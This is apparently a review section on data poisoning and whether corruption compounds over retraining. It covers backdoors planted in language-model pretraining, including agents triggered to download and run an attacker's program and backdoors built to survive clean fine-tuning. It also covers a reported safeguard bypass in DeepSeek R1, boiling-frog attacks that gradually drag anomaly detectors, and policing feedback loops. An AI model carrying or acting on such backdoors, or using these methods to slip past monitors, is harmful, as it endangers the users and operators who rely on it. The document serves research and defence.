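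A likely reason for the one failure is that safety training consists largely of dangerous requests followed by refusals, which directly contradict what the poison taught, while nothing in ordinary post-training contradicts the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the pattern well. The poison still had some effect, because the models frequently produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues also note that Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found backdoors that safety training did not remove, but those researchers installed the backdoor after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

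"Survived" here means that the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, because the poisoned text imitated conversations and the models could not yet hold a conversation, so their results don't show how quickly the effects faded.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the corruption after every stage of training. Their models were agents that type commands into a terminal, and the poisoned data trained them to download and run an attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. In another, it was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which can appear on that company's machines without the attacker's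 help. Poison again made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pre-training tokens, and all later training data was clean.

When the trigger was the folder path, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command on 92.0% of test prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When the trigger was the rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. A prompt counted if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so 10.5% could mean as few as one in about 300 attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

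The folder-path figures hardly change across three rounds of clean training. The measured corruption did rise between pre-training and SFT, even though nobody added poison during SFT. Before SFT, the models did not understand the conversational format of the test prompts, so they seldom acted on the association they had already learned. Clean training taught them the format, and they then acted on the association more often. Anyone who tested them only before and after SFT could have mistaken this change for growth in the corruption itself.

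Model size can create the same false impression. With the folder path, success after all training was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, with the same amounts of poison and text. Souly and colleagues found no such rise, but they gave larger models more clean text, which may have cancelled it. If a developer released these three sizes in successive years, each trained from scratch on the same corpus, dividing each year's figure by the previous year's would give a carry-over factor of about 4 and then 1.8, even though no model influenced the next one's data. A fair estimate of ρ has to compare models of the same size.

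Longer clean training seems to wear a backdoor down. Souly and colleagues started with versions of Pythia that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and trained them on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoors weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. If two corruptions start level and each shrinks by a fixed fraction per step, the one that fades faster stays weaker. Unless noise explains the reversal, ρ must have changed during training for at least one of them, so a developer who measures a week of fading can't safely extrapolate it to a year.

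Backdoors that start out much stronger may barely fade. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) took agents whose fine-tuning data was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them further on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and every time on the other. Few attackers could corrupt that much of a developer's own data, so the result applies better to someone who downloads a model that a stranger has already poisoned.

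An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests one such design, P-Trojan, on models that go through successive rounds of clean fine-tuning, first on the original task and then on programming and mathematics. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) explains that P-Trojan chooses the trigger so that training on clean tasks pushes the model in roughly the same direction as training on the backdoor. The more closely the two directions match, the less adding clean data of that kind helps a developer remove the backdoor.

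### Recorded attacks

Accounts of real attacks tend to describe what the attackers did in more detail than what happened to the model afterwards. Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and PCWorld reported that the author, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" without explaining how it worked. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" followed by an offensive phrase, which Tay repeated and added to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases, the attack did not affect its training, and nothing carried over to the next conversation. If Tay also learned from them, the attack did corrupt its training, but users could keep sending it abuse for as long as it was online. Even if its posts steadily worsened, it would be impossible to tell how much was due to what Tay had already learned and how much to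 new abuse. Microsoft withdrew Tay before there was a later version to compare.

The malware samples on VirusTotal were aimed at training data. According to AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers recognised them because they all had the same compilation time and were made from one original with a tool that rewrites a program's code. A case summary from the security company McAfee, filed in a public catalogue as *added VirusTotal case-study*, reports that most of the files would not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as part of the ransomware family. The summary concludes that the samples poisoned the data that detection models learn from.

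An error like this could spread further if one vendor's classification led another vendor's software to make the same one and both then trained on the result. The uploads and the first classifications show only how the corruption got in, so finding out whether it spread this way would require following the vendors' models through later updates, after the uploads had stopped.

The campaigns against Gmail's spam classifier were also attacks on training, but the millions of emails sent measure only the attackers' effort. They don't show how much corruption carried over from one retraining to the next, because a filter with a carry-over factor of 0 could receive just as many. Nelson's pseudospam experiment only simulates mass false reports, which corrupt the labels directly, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded attack on a working mail service.

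Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, relay a report that a security researcher planted text in public code repositories, and that this text entered the training data of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and let users bypass its safeguards. The report covers only one model, so it can't show whether a corruption grows over repeated retraining.

It is harder to tell whether the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation, affects training at all. Hershkovitz describes how it places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training or a chatbot may find it in a search. In the second case, called retrieval, the chatbot looks up documents when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them, without any change to its parameters. A false claim that enters by retrieval disappears from the answers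 once the page is gone from the search results, but one learned in training can remain until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

If a false claim disappears when a user repeats the question with the chatbot's search function switched off, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, though not necessarily from Pravda's pages.

A rising number of Pravda pages would not be evidence of compounding either, because the network's operators publish them. The network's claims would begin to spread without the operators only if people published chatbot answers that repeated them, and those answers then entered other chatbots' search results or training data.

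## Detectors that retrain on the data they accept

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Operators usually retrain it on recent data that it didn't flag, so its output affects its own training data. An attacker can send something slightly odd that passes, wait for the detector to retrain on it, and then send something a little odder. Security researchers call this boiling the frog, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating until it is too late.

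Corruption should be most likely to compound in detectors that retrain on the data they accept, because each accepted input makes the next one easier to accept. For one simple detector, the question of whether it compounds has a mathematical answer.

### Dragging the mean

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that summarises normal traffic by its average. The detector turns each observation, such as a request to a web server, into a point in space, for example by counting how often each three-character sequence occurs in it. It stores the mean, or centroid, of the points it has learned from. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance r of the mean and flags any other. After accepting a point, it recalculates the mean.

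In two dimensions, the accepted region is a circle of radius r. An attacker wants to get a hostile request past the detector, but the request's point, A, lies outside the circle. He can't edit the stored data, but he can send his own requests, and Kloft and Laskov assume he always knows where the mean is. They prove that his best move is to send a point on the edge of the circle, exactly in the direction of A. The detector accepts it, and the mean moves a little towards A. The circle moves with the mean, so his next point can be slightly further out, in a place the original detector would have rejected.

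The corruption, D, is the distance in radii that the mean has moved towards A. Each point that arrives counts as one retraining cycle. Once D reaches 3, the detector accepts a hostile request that lies 4 radii from the original mean.

How fast D grows depends on what the detector keeps. Suppose it starts with n points, keeps everything, and receives only the attacker's points from then on. His i-th point is one of n + i points in the average and lies one radius from the current mean, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + i) of a radius. Adding these steps gives

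D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph first obtained this logarithmic result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof. It implies that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the mean by D radii. If n is 1,000, moving it by 3 radii takes at least 19,086 points, and 4 radii takes at least 53,599.

That protection comes from an ever-growing archive, which also makes the detector slower to follow legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector with a fixed window, in which each new point always has a weight of 1/n and the old mean has the rest. Every attacking point now moves the mean by the same 1/n of a radius, so

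D = i/n

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs only 3,000 points to move the detector's center by 3 radii. Dropping a random stored point for every new one gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which might preserve the variety of the old data. In simulations the displacement still grew linearly, and with many dimensions it grew faster than under the simple rule. On real web traffic, with 250 training points and 20 exploits, this attack succeeded every time and required adding points equal to at most 35% of the original training set.

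Few attackers supply all of a system's traffic. Suppose instead that each arriving point is the attacker's with probability ν and honest otherwise, and that honest points average out at the original mean. An attacking point adds 1/n to the displacement. An honest point pulls the mean back, multiplying the displacement by 1 − 1/n on average. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the expected displacement after the next point:

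D(i+1) = (1 − (1−ν)/n)·D(i) + ν/n

This has the same form as the recurrence for corruption, with a carry-over factor ρ just below 1. The expected displacement therefore levels off at d/(1 − ρ), or ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic has a limit of 0.053 radii, however long he persists. To move the mean by 3 radii, he would have to supply 75% of the traffic.

| What the detector keeps | Attacker's share of traffic | ρ per point | d per point, in radii | Moving the mean 3 radii, n = 1,000 |
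|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point | 100% | 1 | 1/(n + i), shrinking | At least 19,086 points |
| A fixed window | 100% | 1 | 0.001 | 3,000 points |
| A fixed window | 5% | 0.99905 | 0.00005 | Not reached; levels off at 0.053 |

The corruption does not compound in any of the three cases, because the accepted region moves without widening, so the attacker's later steps are no longer than the first. When the attacker supplies every point, the corruption keeps accumulating, though each addition is smaller than the last if the archive is growing. It levels off when the attacker supplies only a limited share of the points.

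The carry-over factor stays at 1 only while the attacker keeps adding points. Each new point reduces the weight of the old mean, which by itself would shrink the displacement. The attacker offsets this by placing each point one radius beyond the current mean. If the attacker stops while the detector still accepts honest traffic, about half of the displacement disappears after 693 honest points, given a window of 1,000.

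Kloft and Laskov's proofs assume a fixed radius, so they don't cover a detector that recalculates its radius from the data it has accepted. An attacker's steps might grow against such a detector.

### When the limit fails

Some real exploits lie so close to the boundary that moving the mean by slightly more than 0.053 radii would let them through. Kloft and Laskov generated attacks of 20 kinds with Metasploit, a tool for testing a system's defences, and disguised them as ordinary web requests. The mean had to move by 0.058 to 0.179 radii for the detector to accept them, which by the formula requires an attacker to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated the attack for the exploit with the highest requirement, and it failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

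The number of requests an attacker needs to reach 5.5% depends on the site's traffic. For a server that receives a thousand honest requests a day, it is about 58 extra requests a day. On a very busy site, reaching that share could take more effort than the break-in is worth.

The limit also assumes that the detector learns from every honest point, even one that now lies outside its circle. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption is artificial. A real detector that has moved will start to flag honest traffic and leave it out of training. If it rejects half of the honest points, then out of every 100 points that arrive, it learns from the attacker's 5 and from 47.5 of the 95 honest ones. The attacker's share of the training data rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the limit doubles to 0.105 radii.

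This is a feedback loop, and in part of its range it can compound. Honest traffic pulls the mean back with a strength proportional to the displacement times the share of honest points the detector still accepts. For example, if the detector accepts 80% of honest points at a displacement of 0.4 radii and 30% at 0.6, and the accepted points still average out at the original mean, the pull is 0.32 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. If two copies of the detector have those displacements and receive the same traffic, honest points pull the more corrupted copy back less, so the gap between the copies widens and the carry-over factor is above 1.

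An attacker with 5% of the traffic wouldn't get that far, because honest points would balance his push at a much smaller displacement. In this example he would need at least 24% to get past 0.4 radii. The growth stops accelerating once the detector rejects all honest traffic, because then only the attacker's points move the mean, each by the usual 1/n. If every honest point lies within one radius of the original mean and the mean has moved by more than two radii, the detector accepts none of them, so honest traffic will never pull the mean back, even after the attacker leaves.

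Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, the share of honest points that the detector flags. If it exceeds a bound α, the operator loads an earlier safe copy and temporarily switches off updating. The expected displacement then stays within

(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α))

The extra term in the numerator allows for the honest points that the detector accepts, which may lean towards the attacker's side. The factor 1 − α in the denominator allows for the honest points it no longer learns from. With a share of 5%, a bound of 0.5% on false alarms limits the displacement to 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. A bound of 2.5% gives 0.080, and a bound of 50% gives 1.1, so a lax bound provides little protection.

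To apply the rule, an operator needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from new traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the traffic first, perhaps for 24 hours. In their experiments, they measured false alarms on 500 requests they knew to be legitimate, and chose a bound of 0.5% so that the protection wouldn't keep interrupting the system. An operator without such requests has to work out which alarms are false, and an attacker has an incentive to make that difficult.

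### When honest data carries the error too

The centroid proofs also assume that honest points don't depend on the detector. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, describes an attack on a system where honest points do depend on it. File-sharing programs and similar networks give each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Every computer repeatedly adjusts its position using the positions that a few others report. One proposed defence learns from the reports it has accepted and rejects new ones that don't fit.

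Chan-Tin and colleagues had 5% of the computers send false reports that changed in steps small enough to pass the detector. The typical error in predicted delay rose from 11% without an attack to 28% after two hours and 57% after fourteen. Honest computers that have been misled report their false positions to others, so their reports stop correcting the system's errors. This may be why so few attackers did so much damage. The attack also worked against a defence that used a group of trusted computers to set its filter.

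The error still grew more slowly over time, by about 8.5 percentage points per hour at first and 2.4 per hour later. Two readings are too few to establish a rate, but these don't look like compounding growth.

### Boiling Frog

The attack that popularised the boiling-frog metaphor among machine-learning security researchers targets the network detector that Huang and colleagues described, which is retrained weekly. The detector monitors the links between 12 sites of Abilene, a US research network, which carry 144 flows of traffic from one site to another. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic across all links varies most, such as the daily rise and fall that every link shares. Normal traffic lies close to those directions, so the detector raises an alarm if they leave too much of the current traffic unexplained.

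The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that will flood one flow. Such a flood would normally leave a large remainder. He controls the site where the flow starts, and during the training week he adds junk traffic to it, called chaff, adding more when the link is already busy. The flow now varies much more than before. PCA picks the directions in which traffic varies most, so one of its main directions turns towards the flow, and the next week's flood lies close to what the detector treats as normal.

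Corruption here means the rise in the percentage of floods that the detector misses. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that one week of chaff raised this percentage from 4% to 24% when it added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. Nelson's 2010 thesis gives a rise from 3.67% to 28% for the same kind of attack. An attacker who could see the traffic on every link would raise the percentage to 38%. An attacker with only a local view needs to add about 18% extra traffic to make the detector miss half of the floods after a single week, and an engineer could easily notice that jump.

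In the Boiling Frog version, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week. Nelson simulated weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. At 1.15, the share of missed floods rose to more than 70% in three weeks. At 1.05, it reached 50% in three weeks, matching the figure Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2008. At 1.02, it passed 50% by the tenth week.

The detector discards any five-minute interval it flags, so it could also have kept the chaff out of training. Under the three slower schedules, it discarded only about 5% of the chaff. Under the fastest, it discarded a lot at first, but after a month its rejection rate had fallen to the same level.

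The attacker produces the growth in these curves by sending more chaff each week, although it looks like compounding. Nelson defines the schedule by the weekly increase in average traffic on the attacked links, so three weeks at 5% bring traffic to about 16% above its starting level, and ten weeks at 2% bring it to about 22%. The single-week attack needed an 18% increase for the same effect. The share of floods the detector misses therefore seems to depend mainly on how much chaff the attacker is sending now, and little on earlier weeks. The comparison is rough because the single-week figure comes from recorded traffic and the others from simulation.

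The slow attack may save less traffic than reported. According to the abstract of *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a Boiling Frog attack needs much less chaff and only a moderately longer campaign. Nelson likewise contrasts an immediate 18% increase with a 5% increase spread over three weeks. If the 5% is weekly growth, traffic ends up nearly as high either way, and the attacker's main advantage is that no single week shows a large jump.

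The rejection rate falls under the fastest schedule because a poisoned detector accepts more of the next week's chaff. This feedback is limited, since a detector that already accepts 95% of the chaff can't accept much more. The detector also trains on only one week at a time, so if the attacker stops, the next week's data contains no chaff. The detector should then recover at the next retraining, unless it has become so distorted that it rejects honest traffic.

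Nelson used simulated traffic for the multi-week tests because PCA didn't work reliably on the real recordings. Abilene's traffic changed so much over the six months recorded that a detector trained on one week often performed badly the next, even without an attack. He built steadier traffic from daily and weekly cycles with random noise and occasional surges, and argued that a detector vulnerable under such ideal conditions is probably vulnerable under worse ones. The results are reasonable evidence that the attack can work, but the exact percentages are less informative about a working network, where natural changes might hide the chaff or cancel its effect.

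### ANTIDOTE

The defence in Nelson's thesis, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures variation. Standard PCA squares each reading's distance from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate the result. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of readings from their median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 395, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. The attacker can't make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large without corrupting half of the readings.

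ANTIDOTE searches for the directions with the greatest variation on this measure. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the bell curve. Without poisoning, it performs almost as well as standard PCA. Against a single week of chaff, it misses about half as many floods as standard PCA, and the difference grows when the chaff continues for several weeks.

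| Weekly growth | Standard PCA: floods missed | Standard PCA: chaff rejected | ANTIDOTE: floods missed | ANTIDOTE: chaff rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | About 5% | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | About 5% | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% | Peaks within weeks, then falls | Rises as the chaff grows |
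| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month | Peaks within weeks, then falls | Rises to most of it within weeks |

With the two faster schedules, the attacker sends more chaff every week but achieves less, because ANTIDOTE recognises the chaff more easily as it grows and excludes more of it from the next training set. With the slower schedules, the detector still admits about nine-tenths of the chaff, and the share of missed floods rises slowly before it seems to level off.

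The attacker in these tests had designed his chaff to fool standard PCA. The method that used knowledge of every link worked best against PCA and worst against ANTIDOTE, which suggests it was poorly suited to the new target. Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning could ruin a detector built on medians, but he left open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

### Detectors in industrial plants

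At first, evidence from industrial control systems suggested the opposite. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that compress a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off the alarm. The operator periodically retrains it on new readings that raised no alarm.

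An attacker who controls a sensor might want to report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps pumping until it overflows. To avoid detection, he first reports values that are only slightly wrong and increases the error as the detector learns from them. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule, but he could still conceal only a few types and sizes of attack on artificial signals. On recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors might be more robust than malware or image classifiers.

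Their follow-up study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), reversed much of that. Their simpler method tries readings halfway between the last accepted ones and the planned attack. If those would raise an alarm, it takes a smaller step, and if they pass, the detector retrains on them and the method continues from there. It concealed six of the seven SWaT attacks they tried in every configuration they report, using between 1 and 39 doctored stretches of readings. It failed to conceal the seventh when the detector had a strict alarm threshold and examined at least ten readings at a time. With the looser default threshold, it concealed that attack too, using only one or two doctored stretches.

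They also poisoned a detector on a running simulation of a chemical plant, which is harder because the plant's controllers respond to the false readings and alter other signals. They succeeded for all four attacks they tried, after 4 to 11 injections. Without poisoning, each attack set off 73 to 349 alarms. After poisoning, three attacks set off none, and the fourth set off 7 immediately before the plant shut down, too late to help.

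The later study is broader and gives the attacker better methods, so it deserves more weight than the original paper's title. However, it wasn't run on a working plant. For each SWaT attack, the detector modelled only three or four of the 51 signals. The researchers also recreated the attacks by altering normal recordings, because the dataset doesn't contain the true sensor values during the attacks.

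The poisoning's success depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues designed the poison for an autoencoder and used it against a detector with a different kind of neural network, all 70 attempts failed. The poison reduced the second detector's error by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

As with the moving mean, each accepted step makes the next one possible, and the attacker has to supply every step. Kravchik and colleagues found that, on artificial signals and with unlimited time, they could teach the detector to accept almost any attack. But they doubted this would work in practice, because natural changes in the plant would make the old poison ineffective. In other words, they expected the carry-over factor to be below 1, though they didn't measure it.

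Several changes made attacks harder. Lowering the alarm threshold meant the attacker needed more poisoned readings, and eventually made some attacks impossible. For SWaT, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer stretches of readings also helped, and reduced overall detection scores by only 2% to 4%. Another option is to run two detectors, one on short stretches and one on long ones, and sound the alarm if either detects an anomaly. In one test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector and 5 to fool the second, but 62 to fool both.

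### Newer ways of updating

Detectors that learn continuously have become more common since these experiments. *METANOIA* (2025) describes one that searches a computer's activity logs for intrusions. It learns from new logs as they arrive and revisits older knowledge to avoid losing it. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to update a detector, including retraining from scratch on recent data, continuing to train an existing network, and letting a model label new data itself when human labels are scarce.

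As with the mail filter, retraining from scratch on a recent window discards old poison, while continued training can keep its effect in the parameters. Deliberately revisiting old knowledge could preserve that effect for longer. Self-labelling is the most likely of these to compound the corruption, because a model that mistakes an attack for normal traffic adds the mislabelled traffic to its next training set. These are expectations based on the recurrence, and the experiments on PCA and autoencoders don't settle them.

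### Damage that builds up unseen

In the attacks on detectors, the harm grows as the poisoning proceeds, so an operator who measures the right thing can see it growing. Pang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that an attacker can poison a model first and cause the harm later. Their target is a classifier that updates itself on each new batch of data. The attacker first alters the batches so that the model stays accurate but becomes unusually sensitive to one particular later batch, the trigger. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy held up during this first phase and then fell sharply after a single update on the trigger batch.

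An attacker can prepare a model so that one later update does much more damage. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new batch. If g is the gradient of that loss, G is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η is the step size, the update changes the loss on clean data by roughly −η(G·g). Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so G·g is positive and the loss on clean data falls. A harmful batch makes G·g negative, so that loss rises. If η is 0.1, an ordinary poisoned batch with G·g = −0.2 raises it by about 0.02. If the attacker has first brought the model to a point where the same kind of batch gives G·g = −20, one update raises it by about 2.

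The attacker builds up the model's sensitivity batch by batch, and accuracy doesn't measure it. Someone who tracked only accuracy would see almost no corruption for many cycles and then an enormous jump, which they might mistake for explosive compounding. A limit on false alarms might not react during this buildup either, since it also depends on the model's current errors. The collapse is obvious, which makes this an availability attack, and the natural response is to restore the copy saved just before it. That copy is accurate but still sensitive, so another trigger batch could make it collapse again.

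## Systems whose decisions produce their next training data

The network detectors in the boiling-frog attacks measured all the traffic, even if they did not train on all of it. A bank that uses a model to approve loans, by contrast, never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives other examples: an employer sees only the work of the people it hired, and a model that predicts reoffending gets results only for prisoners who are released.

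In such a system, a wrong decision can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence against it. Suppose a bank lends to a group of applicants as long as the group has repaid at least 90% of its past loans, and the group has repaid 19 out of 20. Two people working for an attacker join the group, borrow and default. The repayment rate falls to 19 out of 22, or 86%, and the bank stops lending. With no new loans, the rate stays at 86%, so the two planted defaults shut the group out permanently. If the bank still approved a few of the group's applicants at random, the rate would return to 90% after about 16 new loans repaid at the usual rate of 95%.

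A wrong decision can also produce data that seems to support it. Police officers record more crime where they patrol more, and if their department uses those records to choose where to send them next, an area can keep being patrolled because it was patrolled before.

### Police patrols and police records

PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used to plan patrols, treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. Its predicted crime rate for a district is

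μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω·age)

The background rate is μ, and the sum runs over the incidents recorded in the district. Each incident initially raises the prediction by θω, and the effect decays at a rate set by ω. A single false record would therefore fade from the prediction by itself. It could have a lasting effect only if police sent officers to the district because of the prediction and those officers recorded crimes they would otherwise have missed.

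Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. They started from real police records and estimated actual drug use from public health data. According to Ensign and colleagues' summary, the predictions moved well away from the estimated crime rate once the officers' discoveries were fed back into the program, and patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. The simulation involved no attacker, and the feedback worsened a skew that was already in the police records.

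The Markup (2021) notes that the study ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland data and did not examine predictions any police force had used. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it doesn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation is therefore better evidence about this kind of loop than about how police actually used PredPol.

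Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide which district to visit, red for one and black for the other, and puts it back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent crime records, and the share of red balls is the chance that he visits the red district.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the red share eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the final red share follows the Beta(r, b) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The officer's records don't correct the imbalance, because a district that gets a tenth of the visits also supplies about a tenth of the new records.

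Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts' crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime ends up with every patrol. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, where a fair allocation would be close to half and half. The proof assumes that all crime records come from patrols and that nobody corrects them for where officers were sent.

The proof concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. Ignoring chance, when the quieter district's records have doubled, the busier district's have grown by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14, so the ratio between them has risen by only 7%. Starting from equal numbers, the quieter district's records would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the patrols split nine to one. Discarding old records makes the runaway much faster. If each week's patrols follow only the previous week's records, the ratio rises by 10% a week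 and reaches about nine to one after 23 weeks.

Ensign and colleagues included forgetting in their urn simulations by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. One simulation compared the two Oakland districts with the most drug-crime records, 609 and 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 days the simulated share moved towards 100%. Another simulation compared the first district with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 records. The first district had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use, and it also ended up with all the patrols.

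### What one planted record would do

Someone who files a false crime report adds a ball to the urn. To find its effect when the crime rates are equal, take an urn with r red and b black balls and skip the days on which the officer finds nothing. With probability r/(r + b) the next ball is red, and otherwise it is black. The expected red share after that ball is

[r(r + 1) + b·r] / [(r + b)(r + b + 1)] = r/(r + b)

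The expected share of red after a draw equals the share before it, so the expected final share always equals the present share. In an urn with one ball of each colour, an extra red ball raises the red share from 1/2 to 2/3. With fifty of each, it raises the share only to 51/101, or 50.5%. In both cases, the expected share stays at the new level after the attacker leaves. The planted record leads to more red records in future, but only in proportion to the growth of the whole urn. This is lock-in, with a carry-over factor ρ of 1, and the attacker gains most by acting while there are few records.

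An auditor would struggle to detect the planted ball in the larger urn, because with fifty balls of each colour, chance alone gives the final share a standard deviation of about five percentage points, ten times the planted ball's effect.

One planted record can have a much larger effect if the officer always goes to the district with more records, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the records. Ensign and colleagues describe the typical use of PredPol this way, with officers going each day to the areas with the highest predictions. Suppose the districts are tied at fifty records each and no record expires. One record planted in the red district sends the officer there on the first day. Every crime he finds there adds to its lead, so he never visits the other district. The expected red share rises from 1/2, the red district's chance of winning the tie, to 1. If the red district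 were five records behind, one planted record would make no difference.

When crime rates differ between districts, patrols concentrate in the busier one even without an attack, so the corruption is the gap between the poisoned system and a clean one. In the weekly version with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose the busier district starts with 10% of the patrols and false records raise that once to 11%, a corruption of one percentage point. After 23 weeks, the clean system sends 49.9% of patrols there and the poisoned one 52.5%, so the gap has grown to 2.7 points. After 46 weeks, the shares are 89.9% and 90.8%, and the gap has shrunk to 0.9 points. Both systems eventually send every patrol to the busier district, so the corruption compounds only for the first few months, and the attack speeds up a failure that would have happened anyway.

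A persistent attacker does more damage. Suppose again that crime rates are equal and patrols are set from weekly records, but 5% of each week's records are false reports from the red district. If x is that district's share of patrols, next week's share is on average 0.05 + 0.95x. Starting from 50%, it passes 75% after 14 weeks and approaches 100%. In the recurrence, ρ is 0.95, so the corruption saturates, but at its maximum possible value. An attacker with the same 5% share of traffic could move the centroid detector studied by Kloft and Laskov by only 0.053 radii, because honest traffic kept pulling the mean back, whereas honest records here reproduce whatever imbalance already exists. When the attacker stops, ρ returns to 1 and the patrols keep their skewed distribution.

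### Reports, deterrence and discarded records

Most police data also includes crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that including these reports prevents a complete runaway but leaves some bias. By their formula, if reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the 11% district ends up with 53.6% of patrols, when its fair share is 52.4%. Between the two busiest Oakland districts, the busier one gets 59.9%, when its fair share is 56.7%. With reports included, the system reaches the same long-run allocation whatever records it starts with, so the effect of a planted record fades.

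The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may reduce crime where they go, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem, where incidents become more common at sites that inspectors neglect and less common at sites they visit. If patrols deter crime, an over-patrolled district produces fewer records per visit, which partly corrects the error.

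Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered crimes before retraining. If officers go to the red district 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in the black district. Suppose they make 100 visits and find a crime on one visit in five in both districts. They record 18 red crimes and 2 black ones, and the program keeps an average of 1.8 of each. In the simulations, this brought the urn back to the true crime ratio. PredPol, retrained on a 180-day window and run for a simulated year, also fluctuated around the right ratio, although its predictions remained noisy.

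The effect of each change is easiest to compare in the weekly version with equal crime rates, starting close to an even split.

| Records used for retraining | ρ | A corruption of 1 point after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered crimes only | 1 | 1 point |
| Discovered crimes, if sending every patrol to a district would halve its crime | 0.67 | 0.3 points |
| Discovered and reported crimes, equally weighted | 0.33 | 0.04 points |
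| Discovered crimes after discarding | 0 | None |

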